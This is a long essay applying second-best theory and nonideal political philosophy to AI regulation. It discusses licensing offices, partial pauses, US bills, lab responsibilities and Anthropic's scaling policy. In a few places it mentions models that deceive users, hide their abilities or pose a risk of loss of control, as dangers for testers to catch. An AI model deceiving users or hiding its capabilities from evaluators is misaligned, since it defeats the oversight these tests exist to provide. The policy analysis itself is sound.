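The phrase "second best" can mislead. Wiens points out that the best option left might rank 47th among all conceivable ones.

Philosophers have also misread when the theorem applies. Many invoke it whenever a theorist's background assumption turns out to be false, for instance when real citizens lack the sense of justice that Rawls gave to the citizens of his ideal society. Wiens replies that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem concerns a failure to meet one of the conditions that characterise the best outcome, whatever caused the failure, and that they proved nothing about false assumptions. So even though some labs lie, the theorem doesn't show that principles worked out for honest labs are the wrong ones to aim at. A critic who thinks they are needs a separate argument.

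In the 2019 paper, Wiens adds that even genuine obstacles differ in their effects. A cap on one goal, or a rise in its cost, doesn't change how to balance the others, but a rule that prevents the right balance between two goals can. Take an office that tests models for dangerous skills in biology and in hacking, and for a tendency to deceive their users. If hacking tests become more expensive, the office should do fewer of them and weigh costs against benefits as before. If it can find only three biologists, it should do the biology tests they can manage and balance hacking tests against deception tests as usual. But suppose the legislature orders it to spend twice as much on biology as on hacking, whatever the need. The best budget for deception tests might then change too, because a test that catches a model hiding its abilities also reveals some hidden hacking skills.

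Wiens supports this with an example in which the overall value of a society is e × f × s, where e stands for equality, f for freedom and s for security, each between 0 and 1. The society can't have all three in full, because it must satisfy

f + e²s² = 1.

He calculates that the ideal society has f ≈ 0.67 and e = s ≈ 0.76, and that it obeys two principles about how to balance the goals:

f / s = 2se² and f / e = 2es².

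He then requires f / s = 4se², which blocks the balance between freedom and security. He finds that the best remaining society also breaks the principle for freedom and equality, although he says that nothing prevents it from keeping that principle.

In this example, though, something does prevent it. Multiply the principle for freedom and security by s, and the one for freedom and equality by e, and both turn into

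f = 2e²s².

The two principles are a single principle written in two ways, so any society that violates one also violates the other. This makes the example degenerate, and it can't show that people should give up a principle they were free to keep. His example of a cap has the same flaw. Value there depends only on the product of equality and security, so when he caps equality at 0.6, security rises to 0.96 and the society loses no value.

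His general finding still holds because it doesn't depend on these particular functions. If equality is stuck at some level, the conditions for the best remaining society include a correction for equality but not for freedom or security, so those two still satisfy F_f / F_s = G_f / G_s. If a goal becomes harder to achieve, G changes and the original conditions hold with the new G. In both cases the amounts of each goal may change, but the rule for balancing them doesn't. Lipsey's tax figures show the effect of a blocked balance in an economy where the two conditions really are separate.

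In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions how much the theorem tells us about ideals in general, since it concerns ratios between quantities that interact. If people describe societies by things that are good in themselves, if the value of each thing adds to the total, and if more of each is always better, then the best achievable society may also be the closest to the ideal. That seems right, but it is little help to a legislator, because most bills concern institutions, such as offices, tests and deadlines, which interact constantly.

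### A thin office and careless labs

Suppose that the labs' own tests catch 50 per cent of dangerous models before release. (All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.) The government then introduces a licence. Since officials now have the last word, labs put less effort into testing and catch only 20 per cent. The licensing office examines the remaining 80 per cent and catches some share of them, r. Together they catch

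0.2 + 0.8r.

| Arrangement | Labs catch | Office catches, of the rest | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 50% | none | 50% |
| Strong office, labs relax | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Thin office, labs relax | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Thin office, labs don't relax | 50% | 30% | 65% |

The licence works very well with a strong office, even though labs have become careless, but with a thin office it lets through more dangerous models than having no licence would. If r is the share of labs' misses that the office catches, the break-even point is where 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so the licence does net harm when r is below 0.375, or 37.5 per cent.

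All of this harm comes from the labs' reaction. If they go on testing as before, even the thin office adds to their work, and the total rises to 65 per cent. So the two sides can argue about how much the labs' own testing would decline. With the office fixed at 30 per cent, the licence helps as long as labs still catch more than about 29 per cent on their own. A supporter of the bill can therefore accept that labs will relax somewhat, but she has to show that they won't lose more than about two fifths of their ability to catch dangerous models.

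The calculation assumes that the office is equally good at spotting every kind of danger the labs overlook. If it uses the labs' methods or relies on their reports, it will miss some of the same dangers and catch fewer of those the labs overlook. The dangers a real office could catch depend on the staff, access and powers discussed in the previous section, and a weak office may also grow stronger over time.

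The law in this example could be repaired by making the labs' own testing a condition of the licence and having officials inspect how they do it. Checking that a lab has run its tests properly probably takes fewer people than rerunning them all, so an office with few staff might manage it.

This is a harmful interaction, but it isn't an instance of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. In their problem, some condition for the best outcome is blocked, and a planner adjusts everything else as well as possible. Here, a legislature adds an office, companies respond in their own interest by testing less, and the result is worse than before. A planner who could also control the labs' testing would order them to keep it up, and a thin office would then do some good. Advocates who cite the theorem as proof that weak licensing backfires need separate evidence, because their claim is about how companies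 behave.

### Would labs relax?

Economic models produce conflicting results. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer who builds an AI model and a specialist who adapts it for a field such as medicine. The two share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

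In the simplest version, with equal costs and an equal split of revenue, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5 on the model's scale, and each company supplies half of that. Suppose a law requires only the specialist to bring the product up to 0.38. Although the product is already safer than that, the general developer can now stop its safety work altogether. If it had stopped without the law, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have lost too much revenue. With the law, the specialist must supply all 0.38 and still earns a small profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any split of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

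Stronger rules on both companies had the opposite effect. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubled and both companies made more money. Each wanted the other to do more safety work, but neither could trust the other's promise to do it until the law made that promise credible. The companies might lobby for such a law.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing firms that use its AI. In this model, a minimum safety level didn't backfire. It raised investment in safety whether it applied to the provider or to the firms, though a strict one cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to assumptions, since Laufer and colleagues use a simpler formula for the cost of safety and don't model competition between specialists directly. So a weak rule can backfire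 under some plausible assumptions and not under others, and a legislator can't learn from the mathematics alone which assumptions fit her country's labs. Tsoy also deals only with lesser harms such as toxic language and bad advice, so applying the result to a licence against catastrophic models would rely on an analogy.

The little direct evidence available mostly suggests that outside review does not make labs relax their own safety work. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the British and American testing institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. Developers have also said that outside review improved their internal evaluations. But they had agreed to that testing voluntarily, and the institutes did not issue licences. Labs that expect outsiders to look for embarrassing flaws have a reason to look for them first, whereas labs that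 need only official approval have a reason to do whatever earns it. The evidence is therefore encouraging about offices that search for problems, but less informative about offices that only check whether formal requirements are met.

### Partial pauses

The same check applies to a pause in AI development, which in practice would probably be partial. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who ran the survey on utopias, published a list of partial pauses that worried him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Models were far weaker then, but his reasoning is still a good example of the method.

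He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause at once. The pause would be global, backed by regulation, and would cover general improvements to AI, the production of more of the hardware used for large training runs, and new algorithms that could contribute significantly to such improvements. But he feared that campaigning for this would lead to a different outcome. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A temporary ban might cover large training runs but not chips, algorithms or the improvement of existing models, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. A badly drafted rule might amount to an honour system, in which cautious people stopped working on AI and careless ones raced ahead. Or governments might restrict the release of models but not their training.

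Invented numbers can again illustrate the worry about chips. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. Starting from 1 unit, developers without a pause train a model with 2 units after one year and a model with 4 units after two. If a government bans larger runs for two years but lets factories keep making chips, developers stay at 1 unit and then jump to 4 when the ban ends. The two-year delay is a real gain, but researchers can't study a 2-unit model before the 4-unit one arrives. If the ban also covers chip production, developers still have only 1 unit when it ends and must build up from there.

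The value of the ban on training alone depends on what researchers can do while it lasts. Karnofsky thought they could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023. If Amodei is right that they couldn't, a ban in 2023 would have done little to help people prepare and might still have ended in a jump. His argument is weaker against a pause today, because there is much more to study.

Karnofsky also judged two partial pauses, calling both judgments guesses. He thought it would probably be good if Congress banned training runs above the scale of the most advanced models of the time until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks, provided the public broadly supported the ban. He thought so even if enforcement was fairly weak at home and had not begun abroad, and even if the law did nothing about chips or algorithms. He thought it would be bad if a president imposed a pause by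 executive orders that the other party would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and, again, no effect on chips or algorithms.

The two versions have nearly the same gaps, so the gaps can't explain why Karnofsky welcomed only one. The versions differ mainly in how long they would last and how many people would support them. A popular law would show other governments that America took the danger seriously, and Karnofsky hoped this would make stronger enforcement and international agreement easier to get. A short-lived order would be more likely to end before anyone had used the time, and its failure could make the next attempt harder. This suggests that an assessor of a partial measure should ask which pieces the remaining ones depend on, rather than count the missing pieces.

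Wiens's distinction between obstacles can help here, though only by analogy. A universal pause of six months instead of two years is a smaller version of the same policy, and people can plan for it by choosing smaller research projects. A pause in one country, or on one ingredient of progress, changes the balance between countries or ingredients, which makes surprises more likely.

### What to ask about a partial measure

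An assessor can look for harmful interactions by asking what people will do differently once the partial measure exists.

- **Who will do less because of it?** Labs may test less. Insurers, journalists and other agencies may also assume that somebody else is now watching.
- **What will go on building up behind it?** A ban on training lets chips accumulate. A slow licensing office lets unlicensed models pile up, and ministers may then press it to approve them in a hurry.
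- **Who will leave, and who will stay?** An honour system drives out people who honour it. A costly licence may drive out small companies.
- **What will people think it proves?** Customers may read an office's stamp as a guarantee. When a pause ends without a disaster, voters may decide that there was never any danger.
- **How big would the reaction have to be to cancel the gain?** In the licensing example, labs' own catch rate would have to fall from 50 per cent to below 29.

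The last question is the most useful check on the argument, because a clever opponent can describe some bad side effect of almost any reform. If the reaction would have to be implausibly large to outweigh the measure's benefits, the measure is still worth having. If a modest reaction would be enough, the sponsor should add whatever would prevent it, such as a duty on labs to continue testing, or hold the measure back until the missing part is available.

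### "Second best" as an excuse

People who want no regulation at all can easily abuse this reasoning. A lobbyist may tell a committee that a weak regulator is worse than none, cite Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem of the second best, and recommend doing nothing. The theorem doesn't support that recommendation. It shows only that moving closer to the ideal doesn't necessarily improve matters, and the proof gives no special standing to the absence of regulation. A world in which a few companies race to build AI and test their own products already fails to meet many of the ideal's conditions.

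Economists have disagreed about what governments should do when nobody knows in which direction the best policy lies. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that governments should then follow the ideal rule, because a mistaken move away from it would probably do more harm than a correct one would do good. Lipsey replied that in a real economy, which is already far from the ideal, Ng's assumptions would favour leaving everything as it is. But he rejected the assumption that each further step away from the best setting does more damage than the last, because it would imply that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. Without that assumption, he found no general presumption for the ideal rule, the status quo or any other policy, so each case has to be examined separately.

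Lipsey thought they often could. His 2007 article gave the example of cutting harmful emissions by a fixed amount at the lowest cost, where officials can measure the result and roughly estimate the most obvious side effects. He expected useful advice to combine theory, evidence and a good deal of judgment. A narrow AI rule can resemble the emissions example. Officials who require labs to report serious accidents can count the reports, compare them with what journalists and researchers find, and check whether companies have started to hide things.

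The committee should therefore ask the lobbyist which part of the bill would do harm, whose reaction would cause it, and how large that reaction would have to be. If he answers that his employer would test its models less carefully, the company can choose not to do that. Like Messy Bill with his rubbish, it can't use its own unwillingness as an excuse. The committee may still have to take the prediction seriously, and the sensible response is to require the testing in the bill.

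## Judging the steps on the way

The example of the thin licensing office, which let more dangerous models through than having no licence would, covered only one year. Over time, an office may hire people and learn from its mistakes, or lose its best staff to companies. A law that does harm in its first year may do a great deal of good by its fifth. Anyone assessing a proposal therefore has to judge where it leads and what people owe one another in the meantime.

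A transitional duty is one that holds on the way to better institutions. The best-known example comes from Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* that everyone has a natural duty of justice. It is natural in that it binds people whether or not they have promised anything. It requires them to support and comply with the just institutions that already apply to them. Where such institutions don't exist, it requires them to help establish them, provided this isn't too great a burden.

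A biologist who could spend a year at an understaffed testing office therefore has a reason to go, even though no law obliges her. Rawls didn't specify how much sacrifice is too much. A year on a lower salary probably isn't too much, but giving up a career might be. The limit also protects only the person who acts, so a legislator who votes for a law that will miss more dangerous models in its first year can't defend her vote by saying that she sacrificed little.

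### Three tests, and the detours they miss

The natural duty requires people to help but doesn't specify which step to take. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), John Simmons, the philosopher who answered Sen's mountain analogy, drew three tests from Rawls. A transitional policy must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, explains three tests for a policy. A permissible policy doesn't infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply, though Hendrix notes that neither Rawls nor Simmons makes this precise. A possible policy has some hope of adoption in the politics of the day, and an effective one moves society in the right direction. Simmons thought that moral philosophers could judge whether a policy is permissible, but that political scientists, economists and psychologists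 were needed to judge whether it is possible or effective. He also wanted reformers to tackle the most grievous injustices first.

A law that makes labs hire outside auditors, whom each lab chooses and pays, could seem to pass all three tests and still make later reform harder. It wrongs nobody, the labs can accept it, and the auditors will find some flaws. But auditors who depend on labs for their income will compete to cause the least trouble. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects this to happen under an audit law in Illinois, where the state lacks the means to police the auditors. After ten years there might be a prosperous auditing industry with its own lobbyists, and voters who thought the problem solved, which would make a public testing office harder to create than if the law had never passed.

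Invented numbers show when such a detour matters. Suppose the audit law is worth 10 points now and leaves a 10 per cent chance of a public office later, which would be worth 50. A small public office is worth only 4 points now but leaves a 40 per cent chance of the full one. The totals are

10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15 and 4 + 0.4 × 50 = 24.

The small office is the better step if it raises the chance of the full one by more than 12 percentage points, because 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12. If the full office were worth only 15 points, the small office would have to raise that chance by more than 40 percentage points. A reformer who gives up a fairly certain gain for a distant one should be able to say how much she expects her choice to raise the chance of the distant gain.

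Simmons himself handles detours by applying the tests to whole strategies. A policy must be possible and effective as part of a plan to end all injustice, so a morally worse policy can be the right one if the better one would make that goal permanently unreachable. But this requires knowing what the ideal is, which is hard to identify and may change. Hendrix suggests that even if the ideal is logically prior, people need not work it out first, and may do best to start with the injustices they already know how to reduce.

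### Reforms that collide and reforms that wait

Jacob Barrett, one of the philosophers who favour institutions that help a society learn, distinguishes two ways in which sensible steps can go wrong. In one, which he calls combinatorial complexity, two reforms would each improve matters alone but together make things worse. Suppose one law requires labs to report every dangerous malfunction, and another makes labs pay damages for malfunctions they knew about. Each is reasonable, but when both are in force, every report becomes evidence against the lab that filed it, which gives labs a reason not to look hard for malfunctions. Legislators could fix this by barring courts from using the reports, but they would first have to notice the conflict, and they might miss it if different committees wrote the two laws.

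Barrett's other problem is transitional complexity, in which two reforms are good together but the first makes the second harder to achieve. For example, some people want both a more generous welfare state and more open borders, but fear that opening the borders first would weaken support for welfare. In AI policy, companies want one national rule instead of fifty state ones, and campaigners want a national testing office. Congress could provide both. If it overrides the state laws first and only promises the office, the companies will have little reason to keep bargaining, whereas if it builds the office first, they will still have a reason to bargain for the national rule.

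An assessor can look for conflicts by comparing a bill with existing laws. To judge the order of reforms, she has to ask who would still need a deal after the first one passed.

### An office that gets better

Suppose the licensing example from the last section, with its invented figures, runs for three years. As the office hires and learns, the share it catches of the models that labs miss rises from 30 per cent to 60 and then 90. If labs relax as they did in that example, overall detection is 44 per cent in the first year, 68 in the second and 92 in the third, compared with a steady 50 without a licence.

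If ten dangerous models come up each year, the licence lets 0.6 more of them through in the first year than having no licence would. It then stops 1.8 more in the second year and 4.2 more in the third. Accepting the worse first year therefore results in a net 5.4 more dangerous models being stopped over the three years.

If the office never improves, detection stays at 44 per cent. The licence then causes a loss of 0.6 models every year, or 1.8 over three years, and the total keeps growing for as long as the law stands. The first year's results don't distinguish this office from the one that will improve.

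Supporters don't have to be sure which kind they are creating. If q is the probability that the office improves on schedule, the expected three-year gain is

5.4q − 1.8(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above 0.25. If legislators can tell after two years that the office is stuck, and repeal the licence, a failure costs only 1.2 models and q needs to be above only about 0.18. That assumes the labs would rebuild their own testing as soon as the licence disappeared, which may be optimistic if they have dismissed their testers.

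Waiting a year for the office to improve avoids the bad start if its staff can learn by practising on models that labs submit voluntarily, but only postpones it if they learn solely from real applications. A trial year might solve this problem. The office would examine every model and tell the lab what it found but would approve nothing, so no lab could rely on official approval. If labs went on testing as before and fixed what the office found, detection in that year would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65 per cent.

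| Year | No licence | Office improves | Office never improves | Trial year, then licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 44% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% | 44% | 68% |
| 3 | 50% | 92% | 44% | 92% |
| Models stopped, of 30 | 15 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 22.5 |

The sums count every missed model as equally bad. If models grow more dangerous each year, catching the later ones matters more, and there is a stronger case for accepting an early loss. But if one release in the first year could start a pandemic, no later gain would make up for it.

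### Writing the next step into the law

One way legislators can make a good sequence more likely is to use a sunset clause, which ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless they renew it. Because legislatures often fail to act, the clause favours whoever gains if the provision lapses. Companies that dislike a safety duty benefit from a sunset on it, as do people who made a concession to those companies if the concession has a sunset.

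If a law has a review date, someone has to report on how it is working, and the report is more useful if the law specifies in advance what to measure. In the licensing example, reviewers could give the office models in which researchers had planted known dangers, and count how many it found. Because a review with no consequences may change nothing, the scheme could return to its trial form automatically if the rate is below the break-even point of 37.5 per cent.

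Staged thresholds bring in developers or duties a few at a time. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), sorts companies by size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need continuous outside assessment. An official could raise these thresholds by rule, but Trahan's office describes no power to lower them. If engineers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to act again to cover those models.

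Legislators can also write powers that take effect only once the office has the capacity to use them. A bill might say that no lab needs a licence until the office has 11 qualified testers and a secure place to work. A hostile minister could then delay licensing by refusing to hire enough testers, so the bill could have an independent auditor count them and have outside laboratories take over the testing if the office isn't ready by a fixed date.

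### From disclosure to the power to block

Some reformers deliberately choose a weak first step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic at first asked governments for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that early rules would impose pointless work and miss the real dangers, as Anthropic had seen with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, those that matter little may well take up 95 per cent of the effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

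So Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use the evidence to write narrower and stronger rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the time for such rules had come, chiefly because of Mythos's hacking abilities. He proposed something like the regulation of aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. He thought still stronger measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

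The sequence makes sense in theory, but it is less clear that the first step led to the second. Bullock reports that federal drafters copied parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word, so the disclosure laws at least supplied definitions and tested language. But Amodei credits Mythos with changing policymakers' minds, and Anthropic itself announced that model's abilities. The laws may also produce less detailed evidence than he hoped. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework that describes its safety practices in general terms.

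Hendrix's main argument is that anyone planning reform needs a theory of what is blocking it. One theory, which he takes from John Stuart Mill, is that the main obstacle is unexamined inherited ideas, which open discussion gradually removes. Another, from Marx, is that the obstacle is economic organisation, which mistaken beliefs mostly reflect. Asking for disclosure first is a good plan if legislators lack facts, but a weaker one if Massie, the outgoing congressman, was right that they won't offend the companies that pay for their campaigns.

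The years of waiting also had a drawback. A disclosure law trains few government testers, and Amodei concedes that policymakers' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Legislators could have funded a testing office while staying just as cautious about rules. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence should trigger the nuclear-style stage. Anthropic would have to obey the rules he proposes. That doesn't make his reasoning wrong, but it is a good reason to want the triggers in writing before they are needed.

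### What the Great American AI Act would open and close

Before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft to gather comments before its formal introduction. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire independent verification organisations (private auditors with a federal licence). In return, for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

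Several terms would make later reform easier. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). CAISI could pay experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. It would also write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, which Illinois can't easily do. From 2028 its director would advise every year on whether key definitions needed updating, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thinks building federal expertise is among the best reasons to pass such a bill, because a government that suddenly needs to regulate AI strictly can't acquire it in a few months.

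The timetable is tight, though. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, gives the commerce secretary 60 days to establish CAISI in law and another three months to appoint a director. Large developers must hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, which leaves a new director about seven months to write the rules and license the first firms. CAISI's existing staff could start earlier, but it would be safer for the audit requirement to take effect once enough auditors are licensed than on a fixed date.

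The override of state laws is the term most likely to rule out later options. Trahan's office says that its three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. The draft's transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that CAISI's funding runs from 2027 to 2029. These dates strengthen the case for the limit. If Congress did nothing, companies would face state laws again and campaigners would lose the federal audits, so both sides would have a reason to bargain. The drawback is that an expert deciding in 2028 whether to leave a lab for CAISI would know that its funding might end the next year.

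Bullock thinks the draft is the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but that it would do net harm as written. His main worry is that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a stopgap passed in 2026 could last indefinitely. If he is right, the override is an example of Barrett's second problem, in which a reform that is good in itself makes the next one harder.

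How much it would close depends on how courts read "specifically regulating". Trahan's office names three state safety laws that the federal rules would replace and two Californian laws, on training-data summaries and labels for AI-generated media, that they would override wholly or partly. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than what it is called. The Supreme Court once struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By similar reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on children's chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

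Congress could keep the bargain but change the order. For example, it could leave state safety laws in force until CAISI had licensed its auditors and received the first reports, and then preempt them. Companies would face overlapping rules for a while, which would give them a reason to help CAISI get started.

Under the draft, auditors could conclude that a developer's precautions were inadequate, but Bullock finds it unclear whether anyone could then make the developer improve them. Amodei's proposal would fill that gap with a power to block, as would the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. Under the Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days by provisional order or 90 days by final order. Renewing a final order would require a new finding, and the developer could get a quick hearing at which the government would have to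 justify the suspension.

The newer bill also overrides less state law, since states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. But it would block any new state duty on transparency, audits or incident reports aimed at catastrophic risk. Trahan's office mentions no expiry date for this override, so it may be permanent, whereas the earlier, broader one would have been temporary. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June order against Anthropic, but if the emergency orders proved too weak, officials would have to wait for Congress to act.

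Neither bill had reached a vote in the full House by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees had done so by then. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 have to start again, so their sponsors will get another chance to choose the order. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, already calls the FRONTIER Act "only the first step", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

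### Who pays in the meantime

In the example of the improving office, the first year's burden falls on people harmed by the extra 0.6 dangerous models, who may be customers, bystanders or people who have never heard of the lab. Under the Great American AI Act, those bearing the burden would include residents of states whose laws would lapse before federal protection worked. Labs would bear some of it too, through audits and delays, but they have lawyers and can bargain over the terms.

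Unanimous agreement would be the wrong test because hardly anyone consents individually to a law, and approval from organised groups isn't a good substitute. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Such groups may object for opposite reasons, and none of them necessarily speaks for the people who would bear the early losses.

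It is fairer to ask whether those people could know about the loss in advance, whether they can remove the legislators who imposed it, and whether they share in the later gain. The improving office does reasonably well on the last question, because the same public bears the loss in year one and gets most of the benefit by year three. That is easier to justify than sacrificing one generation for the next. But someone who dies in the first year gets none of the later benefit, so a sponsor who could run a trial year instead needs a strong reason not to.

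Sponsors often do worst on openness. They rarely tell voters that a safety law may make them less safe at first, because opponents would quote the admission. But if they don't, people will take the office's early approvals as proof of safety and be less careful themselves. An easy remedy would be a notice on every first-year approval stating what the office had not yet learned to test for.

State residents who lose a law without getting a federal one in return have a different complaint. The override would have democratic authority, since they elect members of Congress as well as state legislators. But Idaho has passed a law on the safety of conversational AI, and a voter there might lose it in exchange for audits of catastrophic risk that do nothing about her child's chatbot. Bullock thinks it makes no political sense to override laws with determined supporters and offer nothing comparable.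 In this case, an unfair term would also make the bill harder to pass.

People in other countries can't vote on these proposals, even though a dangerous model that an American office fails to catch can help someone attack a hospital in Nairobi. The Great American AI Act would have American agencies form coalitions with allied governments on research and technical standards. That would give those governments a say in how to test models but not in how much early risk to accept. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish their audit reports with sensitive passages removed, so Kenyan officials could at least read them and decide whether to warn their hospitals.

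## What a lab should do while its rivals do not comply

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act is law yet, so a lab that wants the whole industry to slow down has to decide what to do while its rivals carry on. It might think it owes less than it would if everyone cooperated, because one company's caution achieves little. It might also think it owes the same, or that it owes more to make up for the others. Philosophers have mostly discussed this choice with examples from charity and rescue, where the burden is easier to measure.

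### Fair shares and other people's slack

Suppose 100 well-off people could end a famine by giving £1,000 each, but 50 of them give nothing. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), holds that the other 50 don't have to give more than £1,000 each. He sees helping people in need as a shared project, so he thinks it unfair to ask people who do their part to give more because others don't. On his view, the sacrifice each person can be asked to make depends on what she would have had to give up if everyone had complied.

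The contrary view is that people must also do the share of those who do not comply. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On that principle, the 50 givers owe at least £2,000 each, since people will starve if they stop at £1,000.

Rescues are the hardest cases for Murphy. Two children are drowning, and each of two swimmers could save one or both. One swimmer walks away. If the other saves one child, she has done her share, but hardly anyone thinks she may leave the second to drown. Anja Karnein explains why in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). The remaining swimmer has a fair complaint against the man who walked away, but the second child shouldn't suffer for what he did.

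David Miller takes a middle position in "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011). He argues that someone who has done her fair share has done all that justice requires, and nobody may force her to do more. The unmet duty still belongs to those who failed to do their share, though she may have strong humanitarian reasons to step in. Applied to AI, this suggests that a government could rightly compel every lab to do its share, but not compel careful labs to make up for what careless ones leave undone. A careful lab might still have good reason to do so voluntarily.

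These arguments were about individuals, and a few things change when they are applied to labs. One is that a lab can't always make up for what others fail to do. A donor can give twice as much to cover for someone who gives nothing, but a lab that pauses for twice as long doesn't make up for a rival that never pauses. A careful lab can still help the others by publishing safety research, sharing a fix for a security flaw, or helping to pay for public testing.

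Acting alone often costs a lab more than acting together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month pause would cost each lab $2 billion if all of them joined, but would cost a lone lab $10 billion because its customers would leave. Murphy's limit would excuse the lab from pausing alone, since no one has to lose more than she would if everyone complied. The lab would still have to bear up to $2 billion in costs to do whatever does the most good given how others are actually behaving. Its chief executive could not use Murphy's theory to cite unfairness and carry on as before.

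The most important distinction is between a lab's duty not to harm people and its duty to do its fair share to make AI safer in general, through research, outside testing and slower progress. Other labs' failures don't weaken the duty not to harm people. If nine factories poison a river, the tenth isn't entitled to join them. Likewise, a lab can't justify releasing a model that would help someone make a pandemic virus by pointing out that others have been careless.

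### Promising to stop

*Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, introduced the example of the professor who accepts reviews and never writes them. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who delivers. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. They also think he ought to accept and write, since that is the best course open to him, so he doesn't escape criticism. Their opponents think he ought to accept, and that his unreliability is no excuse for declining.

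A lab faces the same choice when it considers promising to stop if its models reach some threshold of danger. Say that promising and then stopping is worth 100 points, promising nothing is worth 60, and promising and then carrying on is worth 30. (These are invented figures.) The broken promise scores worst because legislators may have put off a law in reliance on it, and because it teaches rivals that such promises mean nothing. If p is the probability that the lab would really stop, it should promise when

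100p + 30(1 − p) > 60,

which holds when p is above about 0.43.

On these figures, a lab that puts its own p at 0.3 would do better not to make the promise. But it has some control over p. The philosopher Douglas Portmore thinks a person's options depend on what her present intentions could bring about, and a lab can do a good deal now to make itself more likely to comply later. It can write down the threshold before any of its models is near it, give the decision to people who own no shares in the company, and tell outsiders what to look for. If this raises p to 0.6, the promise is worth 72 points. So before a lab withdraws a promise because it would probably break it, it should try to make the promise easier to keep.

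### From fixed thresholds to clauses about rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the early versions, the company made a unilateral commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 as version 3.0. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, explains that Anthropic made the change because the overall danger depends on many developers. If one paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

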